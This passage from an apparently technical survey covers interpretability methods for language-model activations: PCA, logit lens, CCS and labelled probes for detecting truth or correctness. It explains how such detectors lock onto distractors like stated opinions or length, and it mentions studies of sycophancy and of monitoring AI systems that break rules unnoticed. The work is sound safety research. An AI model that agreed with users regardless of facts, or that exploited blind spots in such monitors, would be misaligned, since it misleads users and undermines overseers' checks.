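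The choice of axes raises a similar problem. The plane containing t_G and t_P also contains the separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, and either pair of axes describes it. Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P, though classifying affirmative and negated statements separately might seem more natural. They based this preference on comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", a kind of statement they had not used to find the plane. True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the model did not seem to treat them as either affirmative or negated.

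Requiring perpendicular components did little harm here, because PCA's components closely matched the fitted directions. It can do much more harm when the directions for two properties overlap. Suppose a model represents sentiment and formality along directions 60° apart, and that the two properties are independent and vary equally. PC1 is then the sum of the two directions, with 75% of the variance, and PC2 is their difference, with 25%. Each component mixes the two properties equally, with an absolute correlation of about 0.71 with each.

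The top texts on PC1 would be cheerful and formal, and those on PC2 would be cheerful and informal. A reader might name PC1 after whichever property was easier to notice. Plotting the texts on both components and marking each property in turn would show that each property varies along a diagonal. Correlating every property with every component would also show that each component is related to both properties.

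### Option position

A leading component often reflects how the researcher laid out the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* ran PCA on activations at the option letters in four-option questions. The simplest questions stated an object's colour and then asked for it. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the activations clustered by option, and PC1 separated the first option from the later ones.

The first option is normally also option A, so PC1 could have followed either an option's letter or its place in the list. To distinguish the two, the study reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options and ran PCA again. Llama's clusters mostly followed the order of the options. Qwen3-8B had looked like Llama until then, but the arrangement of its clusters changed substantially, which suggests that its activations mix the order of the options with the order of the alphabet.

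The first option remained unusual in both models after the relabelling. This may be because the model has no earlier option to compare it with. Alternatively, the activation at each letter may partly encode whether an earlier option was correct, which is impossible at the first letter. Consistent with the second explanation, the points within each letter's cluster separated further according to whether the preceding option was correct, most clearly in the middle layers.

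That smaller pattern might reflect repeated words rather than correctness, because in the colour task only the correct option repeats a word from the question. The study therefore repeated the plots with school science questions, where the answer doesn't normally appear in the question. Right and wrong options showed some separation in certain layers, but much less clearly. Labelled probes could still identify the correct option in late layers, so a lack of visible clusters in the first two components doesn't show that the information is missing.

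### Stage of reasoning

Pooling activations from different points in a computation has a similar effect. Some experimental models reason without writing words, by feeding their activations back in as input for a fixed number of steps. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, COCONUT and CODI, both based on the small model GPT-2. Each model took six steps on every school mathematics problem, and the PCA pooled the activations from all six.

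PC2 in COCONUT and PC1 in CODI separated the early steps from the late ones, with the middle steps in between. The average paths for correctly and incorrectly answered problems were almost the same on the plot. These components therefore tracked how far the model had got, with no visible sign of whether its answer would be correct.

In Duraipandian and colleagues' plots of COCONUT activations, the first two principal components of the pooled data don't separate correct from incorrect paths. They conclude that linear PCA can't separate them, which is a broader claim than the plots support. Every problem contributes an early and a late activation, so differences between steps are bound to add variance. Running PCA on one step at a time, or subtracting each step's average before pooling, would remove those differences. A signal related to correctness might or might not then appear in a leading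 component.

### Style across repeated answers

Answers sampled from the same question share its topic and difficulty but still differ in style. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, used these differences to look for stylistic directions without labels. They sampled 30 answers to a prompt, averaged each answer's activations in the second-to-last layer, and kept the top two principal components. For each component, they generated two contrasting texts, one with the component added to the model's activations and one with it subtracted. They used a language model to name the main stylistic difference between the texts in one word.

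To check the names, Mallavarapu and Gu asked people which stylistic controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched a requested control. With PCA on a numerical summary of the texts instead of the model's activations, 38.4% matched, and the components mostly reflected surface properties such as length. With activations from DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% matched. Mallavarapu and Gu attribute this to formatting and structure, which seemed to dominate that model's leading components.

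People also rated how well the contrasting texts fitted the names, and 75.6% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This supports the names as descriptions of the generated texts. It is weaker evidence about what the components measured in the original answers, because the naming model was given only two artificial extremes and had to choose a single word, even for a component that mixed formality with length. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length or formatting.

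In repeats of the whole process with new samples, similar names reappeared among the top two components 82.5% of the time. This measures how stable the names are, but a naming model that often answers "formality" would produce some of that agreement whatever the components represent. It would help to put random directions through the same process and see how often their names match people's requests. It would also help to have people rate the 30 original answers for the proposed style, without seeing the component's scores, and then correlate the ratings with those scores.

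PC1 may reflect the formality or layout of answers even after within-question centring. If a model's wrong answers are more casual than its right ones, a component that reflects formality will also correlate with the correctness labels.

### Projecting a component onto the vocabulary

Another way to interpret a component is to see which words it would make the model more likely to produce. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to a component v gives

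scores = W_U v.

The highest-scoring tokens are those that v promotes most strongly, and scoring −v the same way gives the tokens at the opposite end of the component. This method, called the logit lens, requires no labels and almost no computation.

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied it to components meant to capture sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which the user suggested an answer that differed from the model's own. Both prompts in a pair ended by choosing option A, which was the user's suggestion in one and the model's original answer in the other. They subtracted the activations within each pair, centred the differences and ran PCA.

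One end of the top ten components in three models promoted analytical words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally". The other end promoted words of agreement such as "indeed" and "sure", along with programming terms like "MockMvc" that have no clear connection to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the components contain a sycophancy signal mixed with noise.

That may be right, but the word lists only weakly support it. Every difference was the sycophantic prompt's activations minus the honest prompt's, so centring removed the average difference, and the components describe only how the pairs varied around that average. The pairs came from questions on many subjects and had different content at option A, so some of this variation probably reflects subject matter.

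Sign ambiguity is another problem because each component's sign is arbitrary, so the "positive" ends of ten components in each of three models aren't comparable until the researcher aligns them. If the researcher uses the words to align them, the alignment helps create the pattern. Pooling the lists also makes a theme easier to find, because thirty components provide many words to choose from. A fairer test would mix these lists with lists from random directions and ask someone to pick out the real components.

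The projection skips all the layers between the one where the researcher found the component and the output. Chen and colleagues took their component from layer 25 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, but from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, where more than half the layers were still to come. The projection can also favour tokens whose rows in W_U have large norms, because these tokens score highly for many directions. Dividing each score by the norm of the token's row reduces this problem.

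More fundamentally, the projection shows what a component promotes in the output, and this can differ from what makes its score high. A component that follows question difficulty or option position may not promote any recognisable set of words. The method is most convincing when the component comes from the last layer and the behaviour depends on the next word. Kazei's refusal direction met both conditions, and its top tokens matched the word that refusals usually began with. In other cases, the word list is better used to suggest hypotheses for the procedure above.

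### Testing whether single words are enough

A component named for something complex, such as "reasoning" or "uncertainty", should be tested for simpler cues. Texts that contain reasoning often also contain words like "therefore", "wait" and "let me check". A component that responds only to those words would still have convincing top-scoring examples and promote plausible words in the vocabulary projection.

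The researcher can test this by inserting the words into texts that contain no reasoning, such as recipes or weather reports. Suppose real reasoning scores 3 standard deviations above ordinary text on average, and recipes with a few inserted words score 2.5 above it. The words alone would reproduce five-sixths of the difference, and "reasoning" would be a poor name for the component. As a control, the researcher can insert unrelated words of similar length and frequency, because any interruption might change the activations.

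The reverse test is to rewrite real reasoning without the typical words while keeping every step of the argument. If the scores stay high, the component responds to something beyond those words. If they fall to the level of ordinary text, the words were probably necessary. Rewriting may also change the length or tone, so the researcher should compare these rewrites with others that change length and tone in similar ways but keep the words.

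Neither test is conclusive alone. A model might represent reasoning in general and still use "therefore" as evidence of it, so inserting the word would raise the score somewhat. The size of the effect matters, as does whether it depends on context. A component that scores "therefore" equally high in a proof and in a shopping list is probably detecting the word. For work on correctness, the most useful versions of these tests insert "I'm not sure" into right answers and remove it from wrong ones, because a component that tracks expressions of doubt could otherwise be mistaken for one that detects errors.

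## When a more prominent feature takes the place of truth

Schouten and Bloem needed correctness labels to notice that their top direction in COPA followed sentiment. Without labels, they would have had a large eigenvalue, two groups of questions and no obvious reason to doubt that the groups were "true" and "false". The identification problem is that an unsupervised method can split the data cleanly along some direction, but nothing in the method ensures that this direction represents truth.

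CCS is still open to this problem. Its loss rewards a property that truth has, namely that a statement and its denial can't both be true, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this property hardly narrows down which features CCS could find.

### What the theorems say

Take any division of the questions into two groups, and write h(q) = 1 for one group and h(q) = 0 for the other. The division can be as arbitrary as whether a question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

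p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its answer to every question q is h(q).

Trained probes rarely reach zero loss, so a further theorem covers imperfect ones. For any probe and any target division, there is another probe that gives the target answers with exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the target, the new probe replaces both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. This changes the sign of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 but not its square, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as in the symmetric version that Farquhar and colleagues use.

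The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe on the model's activations could express them. On the training questions, requiring the probe to be linear rules out little, because with 500 questions and 4,096 dimensions there are more dimensions than activations. A linear probe can therefore usually reproduce any even split of the questions, including a random one. But a random split would not carry over to new questions, so the features that could take the place of truth there are ones the model itself represents.

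The theorems don't apply to PCA, which has no consistency loss and normally has only one solution, apart from the sign. PCA has a simpler weakness. If another feature causes more variance in the difference vectors than truth does, that feature will take the place of truth in PC1.

### How a word in both texts survives the subtraction

Subtracting the activations for the two texts in a contrast pair may not cancel the effect of a distracting word that appears in both, even though the texts should differ only in the answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that this is because a model can represent a combination of two features along a separate direction.

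Suppose each prompt contains a film review, then the answer "positive" or "negative", then a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". Let a be +1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative". Let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't. A simplified version of their account is

activation ≈ shared content + b·u + a·w + ab·m + as·t.

Here u is the effect of the random word, w is the effect of the answer, and t is the truth direction. The vector m is present if the answer affects the activation differently depending on which random word follows it. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one gives

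2w + 2b·m + 2s·t.

The word's own effect, u, cancels, and 2w disappears when the group averages are subtracted because it is the same for every pair. But 2b·m remains, and its sign depends only on the random word. If m and t are perpendicular and m is twice as long, the random word accounts for 80% of the remaining variance. PC1 then separates pairs containing "Banana" from pairs containing "Shed" and predicts the review's sentiment no better than chance.

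The product ab has a more natural meaning if b is someone's stated opinion of the review. It is then +1 when the answer agrees with that opinion and −1 when it doesn't, and a model could easily represent such agreement.

### Random words, opinions and prompt wording

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They used CCS, PCA on difference vectors, and k-means, which divides the difference vectors into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times from different random starts. The table shows the main results for Chinchilla.

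| Prompt | PCA | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Film review, with "Banana" or "Shed" at the end | Follows the word; about 50% accurate on sentiment | Many starts follow the word perfectly; about 50% accurate on sentiment |
| Film review, with a character's stated opinion | Follows the opinion | Follows the opinion |
| Topic question, with a character who avoids one answer | Mostly finds the correct topic | Almost half the starts give the character's wrong answer |
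| TruthfulQA, with instructions to avoid myths | Clearly more accurate than without them | More accurate than without them |

In the stated-opinion experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion. In Chinchilla and the original T5, one mention of her opinion was enough to make the methods detect that opinion instead of the correct answer. The instruction-trained T5 was more resistant, and Farquhar and colleagues used five mentions to get a similar effect.

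They acknowledge that these probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all. A direction that only detects whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" match would give the same results. The model may also have taken the supposed expert's opinion as evidence. A direction that tracked what the model considered true would then move towards Alice's answer too, and would score just as badly against the real sentiment.

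In the implied-opinion experiment, the prompt never states Alice's answer to the question being tested, but it includes examples in which she refuses to choose "company" as a topic because she dislikes capitalism. PCA still gave mostly correct answers about companies. But a plot of the first three components showed four clusters, which separated the questions by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company.

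The last experiment replaced the distracting features with instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. One version of the prompt presented these as instructions given to a "Professor Smith". Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This is debatable, because the instructions could change how the model processes the question. Still, the result shows that researchers have to choose a wording and, without labels, have no principled way to do so.

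Farquhar and colleagues mostly plot their accuracies without giving numbers, so Laurito and colleagues' replication in Mistral-7B gives a better idea of the size of the effects. The table shows test accuracies as percentages and, for film reviews, includes only the prompts with a distraction. CommonClaim is a set of true and false statements, many of which involve misconceptions. Cluster normalisation is Laurito and colleagues' proposed remedy, discussed below.

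| Experiment | PCA | PCA, cluster normalisation | CCS | CCS, cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews, stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal instructions | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, Professor Smith | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

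The labelled probe reached 94% and 85% accuracy, so the activations still contained the review's sentiment when the unsupervised methods failed to find it. Rewording the CommonClaim prompt changed PCA's accuracy by 13 points but did not affect the labelled probe.

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the implied-opinion result. PC1 identified the correct topic for 100% of the company questions, even with the biased examples in the prompt, which had reduced the accuracy of Mistral's direct answers from 96% to 39%. PCA therefore recovered the right answer when the model's output mostly followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Mistral is too small to represent Alice's implied opinion prominently. But PCA had also stayed accurate in Chinchilla, so the two studies conflict only in their CCS results.

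### Cues and competing labels in Llama 3.1

Random words and fictional experts are artificial distractions. Canavan and colleagues used cues closer to those in real data and tested more methods, adding direct prompting and "bootstrapped" prompting to CCS and PCA. In bootstrapped prompting, the model's own answers become the examples in its next prompt. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which are trained on labelled examples from an easier task, in this case comparing two numbers.

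In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was better. They then added a cue that favoured or marked a randomly chosen solution.

| Cue | How it appears | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | "A professor said the answer is …" | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution | Within 5 points |
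| Tense | One solution in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowers accuracy more because it is a more prominent feature. That is plausible, but they infer its prominence from the same fall in accuracy it is meant to explain. Measuring how much variance each cue adds to the difference vectors would test the explanation independently. Unlike an exclamation mark, a professor's answer is also reasonable evidence about a mathematics problem, so some of the fall could come from a change in what the model represents as correct.

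The problem also arises without added cues. Each political statement in the LIAR dataset has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better, except with methods that combined many principal components. An 8-billion-parameter model may not encode whether many of these statements are true. This would explain why the answers matched factual correctness poorly, but not why they matched political leaning.

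Comments from news sites gave a similar result. Most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as or better than the explicitness labels, whether the prompt asked about toxic or sexually explicit content. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting.

A supervised probe had the same problem. The easy-to-hard probe was trained with correctness labels for number comparisons, yet it also followed political leaning. Labels from an easy task don't necessarily identify the property that matters in a harder one.

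### Training sets with only right or only wrong answers

Subtracting the group averages removes part of the truth signal when one answer is more common than the other. If the solutions in the training set are all right or all wrong, the subtraction should remove the whole signal.

Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

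Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising but don't explain it. One possibility is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of the truth signal, but this variation would remain, and PCA could detect it. If the model represents right solutions more uniformly, a set of right solutions would leave much less variation. One could test this by rating how obvious the errors in the wrong solutions are and comparing the ratings with PC1.

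The methods did worse at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, a task closer to real use. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe in Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87. That probe isn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance can't affect it. In the 8B model, it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data.

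Even with balanced data, the unsupervised methods did poorly on this task. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prominent features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall, so a component that tracks length would have high variance but barely separate the two groups.

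Some scores could also be too high because of a difference in who wrote the sequences. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but no steps in the malicious ones. A direction that detected the weaker model's style would therefore appear to partially detect safe commands.

### Questions with no factual answer

PCA gives every question a score, including questions that have no correct answer. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and intermediate scores to the value judgements.

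They measured this by the share of the scores' variance that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. If G is the set of mathematics scores, P the set of political scores, and μ the mean of each set, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The result is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution. It approaches 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average mathematics score. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions. If the two means were equal, 60% would imply that the political scores varied two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores.

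The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting came to mark every politically liberal answer as correct, which a user could easily mistake for the model's considered view. The mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the large difference between the two made the separation by subject more likely. The preference for liberal answers is harder to attribute to the mixture, because it concerns differences within the political set.

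### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove prominent features before looking for a direction. They average the two activations in each pair and cluster these averages. Within each cluster, they subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" activations and the average "negative" activation from the "negative" ones. They also rescale each cluster's activations to unit variance.

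The equation for the random words shows why this can help. Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels every term that contains a, including the truth term, and leaves the shared content plus b·u. The clusters can therefore separate "Banana" from "Shed" without separating right from wrong. Within the "Banana" cluster, b is always +1, so 2w + 2b·m is constant and the subtraction removes it, leaving only 2s·t. With random words, this method raised PCA's accuracy from 51% to 81%.

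With Alice's stated opinion, the same procedure improved CCS by 21 points but PCA by only one. It did not change the effects of prompt wording, where there was no separate distracting feature to remove. Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for either method.

The difference may come from how the activations cluster. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same two words in every prompt, so they can easily produce two clusters. The professor's answer is a different number in each problem, and whether it matches the first or second solution may not change the averaged activations enough to produce clusters. A researcher could check this by comparing the clusters with the known cue before running PCA.

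Small clusters bring back the problem of unbalanced answers. Laurito and colleagues allow clusters as small as five pairs. If all five reviews in a cluster are positive, which happens by chance about 3% of the time, subtracting that cluster's averages removes the truth signal for those pairs. If the clusters group reviews by sentiment, much more of the signal could be lost.

### Combining components and adding easy labels

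If truth isn't in PC1, it may still be in a later component. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of the first 128 or 256 components, setting the weights in two ways.

The unsupervised version adds the components one at a time. Each component gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops components from cancelling each other out, but it also favours whatever property many components share. If several of them partly follow the professor's answer, they will reinforce one another.

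The other version uses labels from the easy number comparisons. Each component's weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC on the easy task − 0.5)/0.1].

The formula gives a component with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. It gives almost no weight to a component with an AUROC of 0.1, even though reversing that component's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.9. PCA's signs are arbitrary, so a researcher should use the easy task to choose each component's sign before computing the weights.

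On the political statements, combining components was the only approach whose answers matched factual correctness better than political leaning. It did not do the same for the news comments. Rescaling the components to equal variance, to keep the largest from dominating, lowered accuracy on problems with the professor's answer.

Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on the CCS loss and the labelled easy examples together. They hoped that CCS would find features prominent in the hard task and that the labels would exclude the irrelevant ones. This probe and the combined components sometimes beat the existing methods, but no method did well across all the tests. Any approach that uses labels for easy examples is also not fully unsupervised, and it relies on the easy and hard tasks sharing a truth direction.

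### Why a failure can go unnoticed

Most checks that don't need labels would not reveal that a direction follows the wrong feature. In the random-word experiment, a probe that distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed" can have a very low CCS loss. PC1 separates the questions into distinct clusters, and it would also separate new questions containing the same two words. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they have found the right feature. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Some of that agreement could arise because the same questions are difficult for both methods, but both also favour directions of high variance, so they can make the same mistake.

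Researchers usually rely on benchmarks with known answers instead. Success there may not carry over, because truth can be the most prominent feature of a benchmark but not of the data that matter. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It performed as well as training on the true labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but no better than guessing on the task about poems that mention the sun. The search can return a coherent set of labels whether it succeeds or fails at the task.

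The danger is greatest when the more prominent feature matches the truth on questions people can check. Suppose a direction tracks what a human expert would believe, and the expert is right on 95% of the questions people can check but only 60% of the hard ones. The direction would pass validation with 95% accuracy, then be wrong on 40% of the hard questions researchers wanted it for. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where a faulty detector might appear to work until a catastrophic failure.

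### Whether finding several features can be an advantage

Schouten and Bloem see it as partly an advantage that contrast pairs can reveal features other than truth, because researchers can then use the pairs to study many properties. A researcher can try to identify each direction that their method, DRC, returns instead of assuming that the first one represents truth.

Farquhar and colleagues' plots support keeping more than one component, because the information about truth was present in two of their experiments but in different positions among the components. In the random-word experiment on film reviews, the first three components showed a prominent division by word and a weaker one by sentiment. When they added the same words to topic questions, PC1 followed the correct choice and PC2 followed the word.

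Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be largely consistent, so adding more logical requirements to the search might not exclude them.

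Researchers can often test for a suspected feature without labels by editing the prompt. If changing Alice's opinion but not the review reverses a direction's scores, the direction doesn't track the review's sentiment alone. But researchers have to suspect the feature first, and the test is much harder to apply to a property such as "what most experts believe", which no single edit changes.

A researcher choosing between two remaining candidates needs labels only for questions on which the two disagree, and a few reliable labels may be enough. If the candidates are truth and expert belief, they disagree where the experts are wrong, so the experts' labels would favour the wrong direction. Questions whose answers become known later, such as those about the results of planned experiments, could provide better labels.

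## Comparing with labelled probes, new data and interventions

An unsupervised method can find a direction that tracks political leaning or the presence of an irrelevant word, even when the activations also contain a signal for correctness. Training a labelled probe on the same activations shows whether they contain that signal. Testing the direction on new data shows whether it works beyond the examples used to find it, and changing the activations along it shows whether it can affect the model's output.

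### Null results and labelled probes

If no leading component separates right answers from wrong ones, the activations may contain no signal, or other properties may vary more. A labelled probe on the same layer, token and examples helps to distinguish these cases. If PC1 has an AUROC of 0.52 and the probe scores 0.92 on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness but other properties vary more, as in the worked example where topic came first. If the probe also scores 0.52, there is probably no strong linear signal at that layer and token, although there could be a signal elsewhere, or one that a linear probe can't detect.

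The signal can be very small and still separate the answers well. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations for right and wrong answers, p the fraction of right answers, and W the variance within the two groups, summed over all dimensions. The difference between the averages then accounts for this share of the total variance:

p(1−p)|μ₁ − μ₀|² / [p(1−p)|μ₁ − μ₀|² + W].

Suppose half the answers are right and |μ₁ − μ₀|² is a hundredth of W, so the share is only 0.25%. Suppose also that half of W lies along ten directions for properties such as topic and length, and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 more, including the correctness direction. Along the correctness direction, the two averages are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC above 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. But correctness is the eleventh component, so a researcher who examined only the first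 ten would miss it.

Training labelled probes on the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 200 principal components and testing them on new questions would show roughly where such a signal lies.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a misleading null result. The study covered 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on TruthfulQA. The researchers attached right and wrong reference answers to each question and recorded the activation at the last token. Labelled probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on held-out questions. In GPT-2, the smallest model, CCS scored only 0.54, so someone without labels might have concluded that the model had no information about correctness, but the labelled probe scored 0.80. The gap was smaller in larger models. CCS scored 0.85 in Mistral-7B and 0.80 in Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the labelled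 probes.

A labelled classifier can score highly even when the activations reveal little more than the model's output does. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct, and compared its probability of "Yes" with a labelled classifier on the activations. On three sets of ordinary questions, the model's probability had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95, and the classifier's was between 0.91 and 0.97. The classifier did much better only on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around misconceptions, scoring 0.93 against 0.48 for the model's probability.

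### Dimensions chosen with labels

Cho and colleagues also reduced the activations to a few dimensions before training a classifier. They used partial least squares (PLS), which looks for directions related to the labels. Let x be an activation, w a direction of length 1, and y the label, which is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. While PCA maximises the variance of wᵀx, PLS maximises

Cov(wᵀx, y) = p(1−p) wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀).

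The covariance is largest when w points along μ₁ − μ₀, so the first PLS direction is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. PLS then repeats the calculation on what this direction leaves unexplained. In the worked example, the first PLS direction would be correctness, even though correctness accounted for only 7% of the variance.

In every model, performance peaked at two to eight PLS dimensions and was lower at 32. The table lists AUROCs for some of the models.

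| Model | Probe on full activations | 1 PLS dimension | Best number of PLS dimensions | 32 PLS dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 0.817 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.94 | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

The table doesn't establish Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the correctness signal has two to eight dimensions. A linear classifier forms a weighted sum of its inputs, so a classifier given eight PLS dimensions still uses a single direction in the original space. The extra dimensions help it estimate that direction, until there are too many for the available labels and it starts to fit noise. The best number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the amount of data. In nine of the 11 models, the probe on the full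 activations also scored higher than any of the PLS versions.

After the PLS step, classifying each answer by the nearer of two averages, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, worked about as well as a trained probe. This is better evidence for a simple structure, because it suggests that right and wrong answers differ mainly by a shift in their average activation. PCA might still not find the shift, since the first PLS direction could correspond to the hundredth principal component or to a mixture of many.

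### New questions and new formats

Even a direction found with labels may fail on other data. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed from trivia questions worked on other factual questions but not on the math word problems in GSM8K. It did work on simpler mathematics, beating the best alternative by 28 to 39 AUROC points on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?".

Training on about 160 trivia questions gave robust results on the other datasets, and 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540, but the GSM8K score stayed near chance however many were used. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, though the success on simple sums is some evidence against this. Alternatively, success on a word problem may depend on reasoning the model has not yet done by the end of the question.

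Training a new probe on the new dataset can show whether the activations lack a signal or contain one in a different direction. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on each of those datasets did much better, so the activations did contain a signal. Training on several datasets at once also helped in the models with at least a billion parameters. In Qwen2-7B, the average on datasets left out of training rose from 0.660 to 0.905, but in GPT-2 it hardly changed (0.500 to 0.503).

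On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. Cho and colleagues describe the two directions as nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. But an unrelated direction would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.18 means the probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order. HaluEval may also contain an easy cue, since even GPT-2 scored 0.977 on it but only 0.579 on SciQ, a set of school science questions.

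Detector performance also depends on where the answers come from. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, Cho and colleagues' detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. This drop is a concern for using directions from contrast pairs to find a model's own mistakes.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found a similar dependence on format. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve GSM8K problems in steps marked "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. A classifier trained on labelled activations from the end of each solution, just before the model gave its answer, had an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems and 0.64 on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K when the model could lay out its solution freely. Those problems came from the same dataset, so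 the classifier must have depended heavily on the format.

### Code in new languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests LAT, again fitted on labelled pairs, alongside other methods on programs written by two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The distribution shifts were between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (LCB, competition-style problems) and BigCodeBench (BCB, practical tasks), and between Python, C++ and Java.

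The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests. "Confidence" is the model's probability of "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. An arrow separates the training benchmark from the test benchmark.

| Model and method | LCB → LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB → BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: LAT | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
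| Qwen3-Coder: labelled probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder: confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss: LAT | 0.767 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.676 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss: labelled probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss: confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.691 |

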